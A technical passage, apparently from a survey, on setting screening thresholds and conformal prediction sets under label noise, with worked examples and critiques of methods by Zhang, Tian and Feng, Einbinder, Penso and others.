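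In practice, the estimate needs one margin for random error and another for impurity, meaning diseased people among those assumed healthy. Suppose the developer uses a rule fitted to other data to select 1,000 people who look healthy, and 28 of them are labelled diseased. With 95% confidence, at least 2.0% of people selected this way get that label. If the developer also knows that no more than 1% of them are diseased, then $b$ is at least 1.0%, and the adjusted algorithm can use that figure with up to 5% extra risk. Without a known cap on the diseased share, the only safe lower bound for $b$ is zero, which means no correction.

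The noisy labels can't provide the limit on impurity, but a study that followed people with similar X-rays could provide evidence for it. The developer could also test some of the accepted people. However, under class-conditional noise, the recorded labels of those verified as healthy would then give $b$ directly, without an anchor-point assumption.

Estimates from noisy data are more useful for checking a bound that an expert has supplied. In the shadow example, an expert might put the label purity at 70%. But then 107% of truly diseased people would need to have a shadow for 78% of the "diseased" group to have one, which is impossible. Either the expert has overstated the noise or the labelling errors depend on the X-ray, and in both cases the developer should not use the 70% figure to raise the threshold.

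## Estimating the noise and the classifier together

The estimators in the previous section look for cases that almost certainly belong to one class and estimate the noise rates from them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this search by assuming a mathematical form for the difference between the true classes. They fit that form, the noise rates and the prevalence of the disease together to the noisy data. A developer doesn't need to know the transition matrix in advance, but the method estimates every entry in it, and an error in those estimates moves the threshold. Like the adjusted umbrella algorithm, the method assumes class-conditional noise.

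### The density-ratio model

The assumption is that the logarithm of the ratio between the two class distributions is a linear function of features that the developer chooses:

$$\log\frac{P_D(x)}{P_H(x)}=\gamma+\beta^\top g(x).$$

The ratio on the left is how much more common the measurements $x$ are among truly diseased people than among truly healthy ones. On the right, $g(x)$ is the list of chosen features, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are unknown numbers. For the usual bell curves, with a mean of 0 for healthy people and 2 for diseased people, the log ratio is $2x-2$, so the score is the only feature needed. If diseased people's scores are more spread out than healthy people's, the log ratio also contains $x^2$, and the developer has to include $x^2$ as a feature.

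The model restricts only the ratio, so the healthy distribution itself can have any shape. By Bayes' rule, the true probability of disease $p(x)$ then satisfies

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=\gamma+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\beta^\top g(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of people who are diseased. This is ordinary logistic regression on the true labels. (The paper prints the prevalence term with the wrong sign in its formula for the fitted probabilities, which matters to anyone who programs the method from the text.) Zhang and colleagues use the raw measurements as features in most of their experiments and suggest the outputs of a pretrained network for images.

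### Why the assumption pins down the noise

Without such an assumption, a developer can mix some healthy people into the diseased distribution and explain the same data with fewer label errors. The density-ratio model rules this out because it requires the logarithm of the ratio to be linear in $g(x)$. If healthy people make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the new diseased group, the ratio becomes $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)e^{\gamma+\beta^\top g(x)}$. This never falls below $\varepsilon$, so its logarithm levels off as the measurements look healthier and is no longer linear.

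Label noise bends the observed data in the same way. Suppose half of the people are diseased, and the X-ray readers from the earlier examples label them, missing 20% of diseased people ($a$) and wrongly calling 2% of healthy people diseased ($b$). The table compares the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of disease with those of a "diseased" label:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
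| Log odds of disease | −4.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Log odds of a "diseased" label | −3.3 | −2.1 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The two rows would be identical if the labels were correct. With these readers, the lower row levels off at −3.9 on the left, corresponding to $b$, and at 1.4 on the right, corresponding to $1-a$. The method attributes all of this flattening to wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues prove that only one set of noise rates, coefficients and base distribution can produce a given noisy dataset of unlimited size. The proof has three conditions:

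- **The classes differ in the chosen features.** With two classes, $\beta$ can't be zero. With more, every class needs its own $\beta$.
- **The features vary freely.** Formally, the values of $g(x)$ must fill some region of their space.
- **The labels are informative.** With two classes, this is the usual requirement that $m_0>m_1$.

Redundant features break the second condition. For example, the share of the lung in shadow and the share that is clear always add up to 100%. A single yes-or-no feature also breaks it, because a straight line fits any two points. In the previous section's example, where an X-ray showed either a shadow or nothing, the explanations with label purities of 80% and 100% both satisfy the density-ratio model exactly, so the method can't determine which is correct. The condition is stricter than necessary. The pair $x$ and $x^2$ fails it because its values lie on a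 curve, but the proof still works.

With three or more classes, the third condition is stricter and requires the inverse of the table of label purities to have no positive entries off the diagonal. It fails when readers grade a disease as absent, mild or severe and confuse only neighbouring grades, so the theorem doesn't cover what seems a natural pattern of errors for graded diseases.

Methods that assume irreducibility treat some correct labels as wrong when diseased people's scores are more spread out than healthy people's. A density-ratio model with the right features can avoid this mistake. Given enough data, a model with $x$ and $x^2$ would correctly estimate that none of the labels were wrong.

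Disease that doesn't show on the X-ray still causes errors in this method, as it does in methods that assume irreducibility. For example, if all labels are right but 10% of diseased people look exactly like healthy ones and the rest follow the usual bell curves, then a threshold that the method estimates will miss 5% of cases will miss 10.9%.

### The likelihood

To leave the shape of the healthy distribution open, Zhang and colleagues use empirical likelihood. Each observed case $i$ gets its own unknown weight $h_i$, the probability that the healthy distribution gives to that case's measurements. Writing $s_i=e^{\gamma+\beta^\top g(x_i)}$, the probability of seeing those measurements with the recorded label is

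$$h_i\bigl[\pi(1-a)s_i+(1-\pi)b\bigr]\ \text{ for "diseased"},\qquad h_i\bigl[\pi a s_i+(1-\pi)(1-b)\bigr]\ \text{ for "healthy"}.$$

The two terms in each bracket are the two ways in which the label can arise. The weights must satisfy $\sum_i h_i=1$ and $\sum_i h_is_i=1$, so that both class distributions add up to 1. The estimates are the values of $\pi$, $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that make the product of these probabilities as large as possible. (The paper builds its formulas on the class with the limit instead of the healthy class, which gives the same results.)

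For a random sample, this is a version of forward correction, the training method that converts predicted probabilities of disease into probabilities of a label. The likelihood splits into one part for how common each set of measurements is and another for the labels given the measurements. The second part gives the forward-corrected log loss with a logistic curve for $p(x)$, except that the developer fits $a$ and $b$ along with the curve. A flexible neural network couldn't learn the noise rates this way, because it could fit the noisy labels by changing $p(x)$ instead.

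### The EM algorithm

Fitting the model would be easy if the true labels were known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each case is to be diseased and refitting the model with those estimates:

1. Choose starting values for $\pi$, $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
2. In the E-step, compute the probability $\omega_i$ that each case is truly diseased, given its measurements and its label. For a case labelled diseased,
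$$\omega_i=\frac{\pi(1-a)s_i}{\pi(1-a)s_i+(1-\pi)b}.$$
For a case labelled healthy, replace $1-a$ with $a$, and $b$ with $1-b$.
3. Set the new $\pi$ to the average of all the $\omega_i$.
4. Set the new $a$ to the share of the total $\omega_i$ that belongs to cases labelled healthy. Set the new $b$ to the share of the total $1-\omega_i$ that belongs to cases labelled diseased.
5. Fit a logistic regression in which every case appears twice, as diseased with weight $\omega_i$ and as healthy with weight $1-\omega_i$. The slopes are the new $\beta$. Subtracting $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ from the intercept gives the new $\gamma$.
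6. Compute the new weights $h_i$ and the log-likelihood. Repeat from step 2 until the log-likelihood rises by less than a small amount, such as $10^{-6}$.

Here is an E-step for four people. It starts with the clinic's values from the earlier examples, where 10% of people are diseased, $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 2%. The scores follow the usual bell curves, so $s_i=e^{2x_i-2}$.

| Label | Score | Term for diseased | Term for healthy | Probability of disease $\omega_i$ |
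|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 2.5 | 1.607 | 0.018 | 98.9% |
| Diseased | 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 62.0% |
| Healthy | 2.5 | 0.402 | 0.882 | 31.3% |
| Healthy | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.882 | 0.8% |

The person with a high score and a "healthy" label now counts as 31% diseased. If these four people were the whole dataset, steps 3 and 4 would give $\pi=48\%$, $a=17\%$ and $b=19\%$ for the next round.

No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a local peak, so Zhang and colleagues recommend trying several starting values. They also describe two ways to add prior knowledge. A developer can set a minimum probability that a label is correct, such as 80%, or apply a penalty that works like adding imaginary, correctly labelled cases to each class. The penalty tends to lower the estimate of $b$, which is the safe direction for a false-negative limit.

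### Setting the threshold from the fitted model

The method doesn't set the threshold by counting missed cases. If $\hat p(x_i)$ is the fitted probability that person $i$ is diseased, then the estimated FNR at a threshold $t$ on that probability is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}(t)=\frac{1}{n\hat\pi}\sum_{i:\ \hat p(x_i)<t}\hat p(x_i),$$

the expected number of diseased people whom the classifier passes, divided by the expected number of diseased people. The developer picks the highest threshold at which this is no more than $\alpha$. Every case contributes, whatever its label, and there is no need to hold any back. But the estimate is only as good as the fitted model, because no verified case ever tests it.

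The theorem for two classes states that

$$\mathrm{FNR}\le\alpha+O_p(n^{-1/2}).$$

The theorem means that for any small probability $\varepsilon$ there are constants $C$ and $N$ such that, with $n \ge N$ cases, the FNR is at most $\alpha+C/\sqrt n$ with probability above $1-\varepsilon$. It doesn't give values for $C$ or $N$. It requires the density-ratio model to be correct, the coefficients to lie in a bounded range and the features to have finite variance.

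This is the large-sample standard described at the start, which a classifier can meet while exceeding $\alpha$ in half of all runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it looks weaker than Yao and colleagues' guarantee, which bounds the probability of exceeding $\alpha$.

### Comparison with the umbrella algorithms

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods on the three normally distributed features that Yao and colleagues had used. In each labelled group, 5% of the labels were wrong ($m_0=0.95$, $m_1=0.05$), and the limit and the tolerance were both 5%. These are averages over 500 runs with 5,000 cases under each label:

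| Method | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella algorithm, noise ignored | 1.7% | 45.9% |
| Adjusted umbrella algorithm, bounds on the noise | 1.6% | 47.0% |
| Adjusted umbrella algorithm, noise known | 3.9% | 31.9% |
| Empirical likelihood | 5.0% | 27.8% |

The version with bounds in effect made no correction, so it isn't a fair test of bounds.

For these distributions, the lowest possible FPR at an FNR of 5% is 27.7%, and the new method almost reaches it. The algorithm with known noise does equally well at its own FNR of 3.9%, where the lowest possible FPR is 31.8%. The two methods therefore rank people about equally well, and the new one raises fewer false alarms only because it leaves no safety margin.

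If the average FNR equals the limit, many runs exceed it, probably about half. Zhang and colleagues don't report that share for this method. In their table, they highlight the method whose average error is closest to the limit, so a method that leaves a safety margin can look worse than one that leaves none.

A developer who wants a safety margin could refit the model to resampled data to estimate the standard error of the FNR, then lower the working limit by 1.64 standard errors. If the model is right and the sample is large, the FNR should then exceed the original limit in about 5% of runs.

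The logistic curve was the wrong model in two other simulations. With features drawn from heavy-tailed t-distributions, the average FNR was 6.2% with 1,000 cases per label and 6.0% with 5,000, so more data hardly helped. A likely reason is that the log ratio of two heavy-tailed distributions flattens far from the centre. Label noise also flattens this ratio, and the method can't separate the two causes. With features spread evenly within two overlapping circles, the average FNR was lower, at 5.1%.

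### Combining the estimates with the umbrella algorithm

The estimated noise rates can also go into the adjusted umbrella algorithm, which does have a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues tested this in an appendix, estimating $m_0$ and $m_1$ from the full dataset. The table shows violation rates for a 5% limit and a 5% tolerance, first with the true noise rates and then with the estimates:

| Cases with each label | Normal, true → estimated | Circles, true → estimated | Heavy tails, true → estimated |
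|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% → 4.8% | 3.6% → 1.6% | 4.6% → 13.2% |
| 2,000 | 4.2% → 4.2% | 5.2% → 0.8% | 4.0% → 20.4% |
| 5,000 | 7.4% → 5.8% | 6.0% → 0.8% | 5.8% → 39.4% |

When the model was right, the combination worked about as well as knowing the noise. It did much better than the anchor-point estimates in the previous section, which led to violation rates above 90% for normal features. For the heavy tails, the violation rate rose with the sample size, as it does when an estimate overstates the noise by an amount that more data can't remove. For the circles, the estimates must have understated the noise, which was safe but raised the FPR from 15.4% to 16.2% with 5,000 cases per label.

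Zhang and colleagues write that the combination has the same guarantee as the algorithm of Yao and colleagues. That doesn't follow from their theorems, because that guarantee requires noise rates that are exact or understated. As the previous section showed, even unbiased estimates can keep the violation rate above the tolerance. A fixed safety margin would solve this in large samples, but only if the model is right.

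These simulations also had equal numbers of cases under each label and at most 10% wrong labels, so they don't show how well the method would work for a rare disease.

### Separate limits for several classes

Some programmes need more than one limit. Software that sorts chest X-rays into TB, pneumonia and healthy might have to recognise at least 95% of TB cases and 90% of pneumonia cases. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, solve this problem for correct labels. If $e_k$ is the share of class $k$ that the classifier puts in any other class, the problem is

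$$\min_\phi\ \sum_k\rho_k\,e_k(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_k(\phi)\le\alpha_k\ \text{ for each class with a limit},$$

where the weights $\rho_k$ express how much each kind of error matters. A TB case classified as pneumonia counts as an error here, even though the patient would probably get further tests. An extended version of the method can limit specific confusions instead, such as TB classified as healthy.

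A programme can always meet a single false-negative limit by flagging everyone, but it may be impossible to meet several limits at once. If the two classes follow bell curves with means two standard deviations apart, the two error rates add up to at least 31.7%, so no classifier can keep one below 10% and the other below 15%.

Tian and Feng solve the problem through its dual, which replaces each limit with a price $\lambda_k\ge0$ for exceeding it:

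$$G(\lambda)=\min_\phi\Bigl\{\sum_k\rho_k\,e_k(\phi)+\sum_k\lambda_k\bigl(e_k(\phi)-\alpha_k\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

with $\lambda_k=0$ for classes without a limit. For fixed prices, the best classifier is simple. It assigns each case to the class with the largest value of

$$\frac{\rho_k+\lambda_k}{w_k}\,p_k(x),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of cases in class $k$ and $p_k(x)$ is the probability that this case belongs to it. Suppose the fractions are 10 for TB, 4 for pneumonia and 1 for healthy. A patient with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% gets values of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5, so the classifier chooses TB, although it is the least likely of the three.

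What remains is to find the prices that make $G$ as large as possible. This is manageable because $G$ is concave, so a search can't get stuck on a lower peak. $G$ also never exceeds the lowest weighted error that any classifier within the limits can achieve. If the two are equal at the top, a condition called strong duality, the best prices give the best classifier. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted error can't exceed 1, so a value of $G$ above 1 proves that the limits are impossible. (Zhang and colleagues print this check the wrong way round.)

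The solver needs only the class shares $w_k$ and the probabilities $p_k(x)$. Zhang and colleagues estimate both from noisy labels with the EM algorithm, which works for any number of classes, and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. They prove that each limited error is at most $\alpha_k$ plus a term that vanishes as the data grow, if the limits can be met and $G$ has a sharp peak. Unlike the two-class theorem, this result gives no rate at which the term vanishes. Tian and Feng describe their own control of the errors as only "approximate", even with correct labels.

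### When ignoring the noise breaks a limit

With two classes, ignoring class-conditional noise made the classifier too cautious. With three, it broke a limit in one simulation. The classes had normally distributed features with different spreads, and each label had a 3.3% chance of changing to each of the other two classes. The table shows average errors over 500 runs with 25,000 training cases:

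| Method | Class 0 (limit 10%) | Class 1 (limit 12%) | Class 2 (no limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ignored | 7.1% | 16.0% | 99.5% |
| Empirical likelihood | 10.3% | 10.7% | 59.0% |
| Correct labels | 10.3% | 10.6% | 58.1% |

When the noise was ignored, the error for class 1 was four percentage points over its limit at every sample size from 5,000 upwards. The new method's results were close to those obtained with correct labels. Its error for class 0 had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so roughly two-thirds of its runs probably exceeded the limit for that class, mostly by small amounts.

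Zhang and colleagues don't explain the violation. One likely cause is that the noise-ignoring method fits logistic curves to the noisy labels. The probabilities of those labels level off before reaching 0 and 1, which a logistic curve can't reproduce, so the solver uses the wrong probabilities and miscalculates the errors it is meant to limit.

The limits may also have been impossible to meet on the noisy labels. At this noise level, any classifier that kept both limits on the noisy labels would have true errors for classes 0 and 1 totaling at most 12.4%. The errors in the table total 23.1%, so the classifier that ignored the noise broke at least one of its limits even on the labels it was given.

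It's hard to tell which cause mattered more, because the printed description of the simulation can't be right. In a companion simulation with equal spreads and the same class means, classes 0 and 1 are two standard deviations apart. Their error rates should therefore add up to at least 31.7%, but the published rates with correct labels add up to about 25%. In that simulation, the method that ignored the noise stayed within both error limits but misclassified 98% of the remaining class, compared with 3.5% for the new method.

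### Satellite images and dry beans

Zhang and colleagues also used a set of Landsat satellite measurements with six types of land cover, 4,435 training cases and 2,000 test cases. They limited the error to 20% for damp grey soil and 10% for soil with vegetation stubble, then changed some of the training labels at random. The table shows average errors over 100 repetitions:

| Method | Damp grey soil, 4% wrong labels | Stubble, 4% wrong labels | Damp grey soil, 17% wrong labels | Stubble, 17% wrong labels |
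|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without limits | 82.0% | 38.2% | 93.0% | 48.8% |
| Limits set, noise ignored | 6.7% | 6.9% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Empirical likelihood | 11.1% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Limits set on correct labels | 10.4% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 8.4% |

The classifier trained as if the noisy labels were correct again exceeded a limit, this time for stubble at the higher noise level. Its error averaged about 70% across the six classes, compared with 25% to 31% for the new method and 23% for training on correct labels. (The paper describes this measure as a sum, but its values fit an average.) An average that high means the classifier misclassified almost every case in the four classes without a limit.

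The new method's average error for stubble reached the 10% limit at the higher noise level, so some repetitions presumably exceeded it. In a similar test on seven types of dry beans, the method kept its average errors within limits of 5%, 1% and 3% on three of the types. Its average error on the other four types rose from 32% to 47% as the noise increased. The average error on those four was 28.5% with correct labels and at least 96% when the solver did not account for the noise.

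## Prediction sets and risk control with noisy calibration labels

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to a trained model without requiring noise rates or a model of the classes. It gives each case a prediction set, which is a list of plausible labels, rather than a single label. If the calibration labels are right, the sets contain the true label with a probability that the developer chooses, such as 95%.

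### From scores to prediction sets

The standard method has four steps:

1. Train a model on other data and choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits case $x$ badly. A simple choice is one minus the model's probability for that label.
2. Compute the score of each of $n$ held-out cases with its recorded label.
3. Sort these scores and let $q$ be the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest.
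4. For a new case, include every label with $s(x,y)\le q$.

If the new case comes from the same population, the score of its label is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks when ranked with the $n$ calibration scores. That score is therefore at or below $q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model makes the sets larger.

This guarantee, called marginal coverage, averages over all cases and is too weak for screening. If 1% of people are diseased, a method that gives everyone a set containing only "healthy" has 99% coverage and misses every diseased person. A screening programme needs label-conditional coverage, which requires a separate $q$ for each label, computed only from calibration cases with that label. The programme then flags everyone whose set contains "diseased". Some of these people will have both labels in their set,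 and a human reader could review them first.

With 99 diseased calibration cases and a 5% limit, the rule selects the 95th-lowest score, which belongs to the case with the fifth-lowest probability of disease. This is the threshold from the first section, for which the FNR averages 5% but exceeds 5% in 44% of runs. Conformal prediction keeps the average FNR within the limit, whereas the umbrella algorithm bounds the probability that the FNR exceeds it.

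### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control extends the idea to errors that come in degrees. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, apply it to software that outlines tumours on images, where the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ is the share of tumour pixels that the software misses in image $i$ at threshold $\lambda$. The loss must never fall as $\lambda$ rises, and it must have a known maximum $B$. The developer picks the highest threshold for which

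$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl(B+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)\Bigr)\le\alpha .$$

The average loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$, provided the lowest available threshold meets the limit. The term $B$ is the largest possible loss, used in place of the next case's unknown loss.

When a screening programme calibrates on diseased people, the loss is 1 for a missed case and 0 otherwise, so the rule becomes $(\text{misses}+1)/(n+1)\le\alpha$. With 99 cases and a 5% limit, the rule allows 4 misses, which gives the same threshold as before.

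A low average loss still allows severe failures in some cases. Software that misses 5% of tumour pixels on average might miss one tumour in 20 completely and outline the rest perfectly. Yeh and colleagues therefore also show how to limit the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. This helps with tumour outlines but adds little to a yes-or-no screening decision, where the average loss in the worst 10% of cases is ten times the FNR (up to a maximum of 1). Limiting it therefore amounts to choosing a smaller $\alpha$. The method also doesn't limit the violation rate.

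### The guarantee is for the recorded label

The ranking argument works for whatever label the calibration set records. If the labels come from X-ray readers, then with probability $1-\alpha$ the prediction set contains the label those readers would give the new patient. Likewise, a threshold calibrated on cases labelled diseased limits the measured FNR, not the true FNR.

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* gives the difference exactly. For class $k$, let $\Delta_k(t)$ be the share of true members whose score for that class is at or below $t$, minus the same share among cases labelled $k$. If $n_k$ calibration cases have that label and no scores are tied, the true coverage for the class satisfies

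$$1-\alpha+\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k]\ \le\ \text{coverage}\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n_k+1}+\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k],$$

where $\Delta_k$ is evaluated at the calibrated threshold. For the diseased class, $\Delta_k$ is the measured FNR minus the true FNR, the gap that determined the direction of the bias in earlier sections. The result holds for any pattern of label errors, and the gap can have either sign. In the example of obvious and subtle cases, it was −5.8 percentage points.

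### Why random errors usually make the sets larger

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that prediction sets calibrated on noisy labels usually contain the true label more often than promised. A random wrong label tends to be one the model considers unlikely, so it gets a high score. More high scores among the calibration cases raise the score threshold $q$, which makes the sets larger.

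The simplest case is uniform noise, where each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by one drawn at random from all $K$ classes. Then

$$\text{recorded coverage}=(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{true coverage}+\varepsilon\times\frac{\text{average set size}}{K},$$

because a random label falls in a set with probability equal to the set's share of all classes. The true coverage is at least as high as the recorded coverage if the sets contain the true label at least as often as a random one. Almost any useful model meets this condition.

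Einbinder and colleagues prove the same conclusion for uniform noise, but with conditions on the model instead. With the simple score from step 1, the model must output the exact probability of each noisy label, and $\varepsilon$ can be at most $(1-1/K)^2$. For two classes, this means at most 25% of labels can be replaced, and at most 12.5% can be wrong, since half of the replacements are correct.

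Another common score, the adaptive prediction set (APS) score, adds up the probabilities of all classes that are at least as likely as $y$. If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, their APS scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. With this score, the model only has to rank the classes in the same order as the true probabilities of the noisy labels.

In a test with real labelling errors, the researchers used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each photograph and aimed for 90% coverage. About 5% of these labels differed from the majority vote. The prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

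For screening, the earlier result on class-conditional noise is more useful, because it allows the two classes to have different error rates.

### How wrong labels can break the guarantee

Einbinder and colleagues also simulated data with ten classes and relabelled members of the rarest class as the most common one, changing 5% of all labels. This noise lowered coverage instead of raising it. They describe such noise as "not uncommon in medical applications", because annotators are likely to mark rare abnormal cases as normal.

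This can happen with a deliberately crude score that ignores the X-ray and is 0 for the label "healthy" and 1 for "diseased". Suppose 12% of people are diseased and readers mislabel a random third of them as healthy, so 8% of all labels are "diseased". With a large calibration set, correct labels and a target of 90%, $q$ is 1 because more than 10% of scores are 1, and every set contains both labels. With the noisy labels, only 8% of scores are 1, so $q$ drops to 0 and every set contains only "healthy". The true coverage is then 88%, below the target, and the programme misses everyone with the disease.

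The paper proves that for any kind of label noise, some score function gives lower coverage than it would with correct labels, and that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large with enough noise. A general guarantee for true labels therefore requires an assumption about the noise or the score.

The researchers still conclude that "a user should feel safe deploying conformal prediction even with noisy labels". That conclusion depends on which kinds of noise are realistic, and their own medical example counts against it. Calibrating separately on cases labelled diseased would prevent the failure in the crude example, because the measured FNR isn't biased when readers miss diseased people at random. It wouldn't help if readers overlook the same cases the model finds hard.

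### Subtracting the noise

When noise makes the sets too large, a developer who knows the noise process can estimate the true coverage and choose a threshold that meets the target. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* does this for class-conditional noise. For two classes, its correction is the same as the adjusted umbrella algorithm's, including the multiplier $M$. The main conformal method controls the coverage of each class on average, and the appendix extends it to marginal coverage and to control in probability.

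Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, start from the equation for uniform noise and solve it for the true coverage:

$$\text{true coverage}=\frac{\text{recorded coverage}-\varepsilon\times(\text{average set size})/K}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The developer can count both quantities in the numerator at any candidate threshold, and searches for the threshold at which the estimate equals $1-\alpha$.

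Suppose a developer has 10,000 calibration images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and each label has been replaced by a random one with probability $\varepsilon=0.2$. The target coverage is 90%. If the prediction sets at some threshold contain 6.5 classes on average, a random label falls in a set 6.5% of the time. For true coverage of 90% at that threshold, coverage of the recorded labels should be $0.8\times90\%+0.2\times6.5\%=73.3\%$. The right threshold is therefore around the 7,330th-lowest score, whereas a developer who ignored the noise would use the 9,001st.

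The difference can make the sets much larger. When $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\alpha$, even perfect coverage of the true labels isn't enough to reach a recorded coverage of $1-\alpha$, so the sets must also include some of the random labels. However good the model is, the sets must then contain, on average, at least a fraction $1-\alpha/\varepsilon$ of all classes. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, that is half of the classes.

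The experiments of Penso and colleagues match this calculation. They added uniform noise with $\varepsilon=0.2$ to the calibration labels of several photograph collections, including ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows the average number of classes per set and the true coverage for the APS score:

| Calibration | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
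|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 1.1, 90.0% | 6.5, 90.0% | 16.6, 90.0% |
| Noise ignored | 5.1, 99.9% | 50.5, 99.8% | 502.6, 99.9% |
| Noise subtracted, no allowance for chance | 1.1, 90.1% | 6.4, 89.9% | 16.7, 90.0% |
| Adaptive method with its allowance | 1.5, 96.0% | 100, 100% | 1,000, 100% |
| Penso and colleagues' method with its allowance | 1.3, 94.4% | 9.0, 93.0% | 20.9, 91.9% |

Subtracting the noise brought the sets back to almost the size they would have had with correct labels.

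### The price of a finite-sample guarantee

The coverage estimate has random error, so a guarantee requires adding an allowance to the target. In the third row of the table, coverage averages close to 90% but varies between splits, so probably about half of the splits fell below 90%. With a target of 90%, an allowance of more than 10 percentage points puts every class in every set. The adaptive method's allowance was 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 16.3 on CIFAR-100 and 46.6 on ImageNet, which has few calibration images per class.

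Penso and colleagues use a different allowance for uniform noise,

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of classes. For 10,000 images and $\delta=0.001$, it is about 3 points. It also gives a stronger guarantee than the adaptive method's average one, because it holds for all but a share $\delta$ of calibration sets.

The advantage doesn't extend to other kinds of noise. Penso's doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2025), derives an allowance for any known transition matrix, but the allowance grows slightly faster than the number of classes and exceeds 400 percentage points in the CIFAR-100 example above. Without any allowance, the matrix correction worked well in the thesis, producing sets of about 6.5 classes and 90% coverage under two kinds of non-uniform noise on CIFAR-100.

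Screening has only two classes, but a rare disease causes a similar problem. The adaptive method's allowance for marginal coverage grows with $M$ and shrinks as more cases receive the rarer label. If the X-ray readers from the earlier examples label 1,000 cases as diseased, the formula gives an allowance of about 4 percentage points in the clinic and 34 in the community. That would take up most of a programme's 5% limit in the clinic and exceed it in the community.

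### When the noise model is only approximate

All of these corrections assume that the developer knows the noise process. Penso tested the uniform correction on CIFAR-10 labels with real human errors, which are not uniform. On one version, which combined three people's labels for each photograph, the correction reduced the average APS set from 1.76 to 1.58 classes, but coverage fell from 91.7% to 88.5%, below the 90% target. On three versions with more errors, coverage stayed between 91.4% and 94.5%. The thesis doesn't make clear whether coverage was measured against true or recorded labels, so these results are weak evidence that an approximate noise model is safe.

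When one class dominates, correcting for label noise with a matrix estimated from noisy data can also be worse than ignoring the noise. In another part of the thesis, Penso used estimated matrices to adjust a model's probabilities to match its accuracy. On a chest X-ray collection in which most images had no finding, the average mismatch at 5% label noise was 12.8 percentage points with the estimated matrix, 5.9 when the adjustment ignored the noise, and 4.3 with the true matrix. At 20% noise, the estimated matrix did better than ignoring the noise. Penso attributes the failure to the imbalance between classes, for which no reliable estimation method was available. The experiment adjusted probabilities rather than prediction sets, but a conformal correction would depend on the same matrix.

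Errors in the assumed noise level shift the results in the same direction as in the adjusted umbrella algorithm. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) studies the prediction of numbers, where the method gives an interval instead of a set. In its test, assuming too little noise made the intervals too wide and coverage too high, and assuming too much did the opposite, although the differences were small.

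### Label noise and a model that may decline to answer

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested calibration noise with a language model that answers a multiple-choice question only if it is confident enough. The aim is to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10%. For each of 100 confidence thresholds, they compute an upper confidence limit on that error rate from the calibration questions, then use the least strict threshold whose limit is at most 10%. They call this conformal risk control, but it tolerates a 5% chance that the error rate exceeds 10%, so it aims for control in probability, like the umbrella algorithm.

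The model was Qwen3-4B, which got 12.6% of the 1,172 science questions wrong when it answered all of them. Salem and colleagues randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 500 times and reversed a share of the right-or-wrong marks in the calibration half:

| Marks reversed | True error rate that would measure as 10% | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Splits over the limit |
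|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

The second column explains the pattern and follows from the earlier formula for labels that flip at random. Flipped labels raise the measured error rate whenever the model is right more than half the time. At 10% noise, even a model that made no mistakes would appear to be wrong 10% of the time, so a threshold could pass only if the calibration half happened to contain unusually few flipped labels.

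Salem and colleagues describe the result as graceful degradation. The model stayed within its limit, but it answered hardly any questions once the noise was as large as the limit. A programme with a 5% limit would reach that point when 5% of its marks were wrong. The row without noise matches the paper's results for an ordinary single threshold, so the test provides little evidence about the paper's main proposal, which sets separate thresholds for groups of questions.

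With correct marks, 11% of splits exceeded the limit, more than twice the tolerance. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but their confidence limit is valid at any sample size for a single threshold chosen in advance. A more likely cause is that they tried 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. They also measured violations on the other half of the same questions, so a calibration half with unusually few errors left unusually many in the test half.

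### When the labels share the model's mistakes

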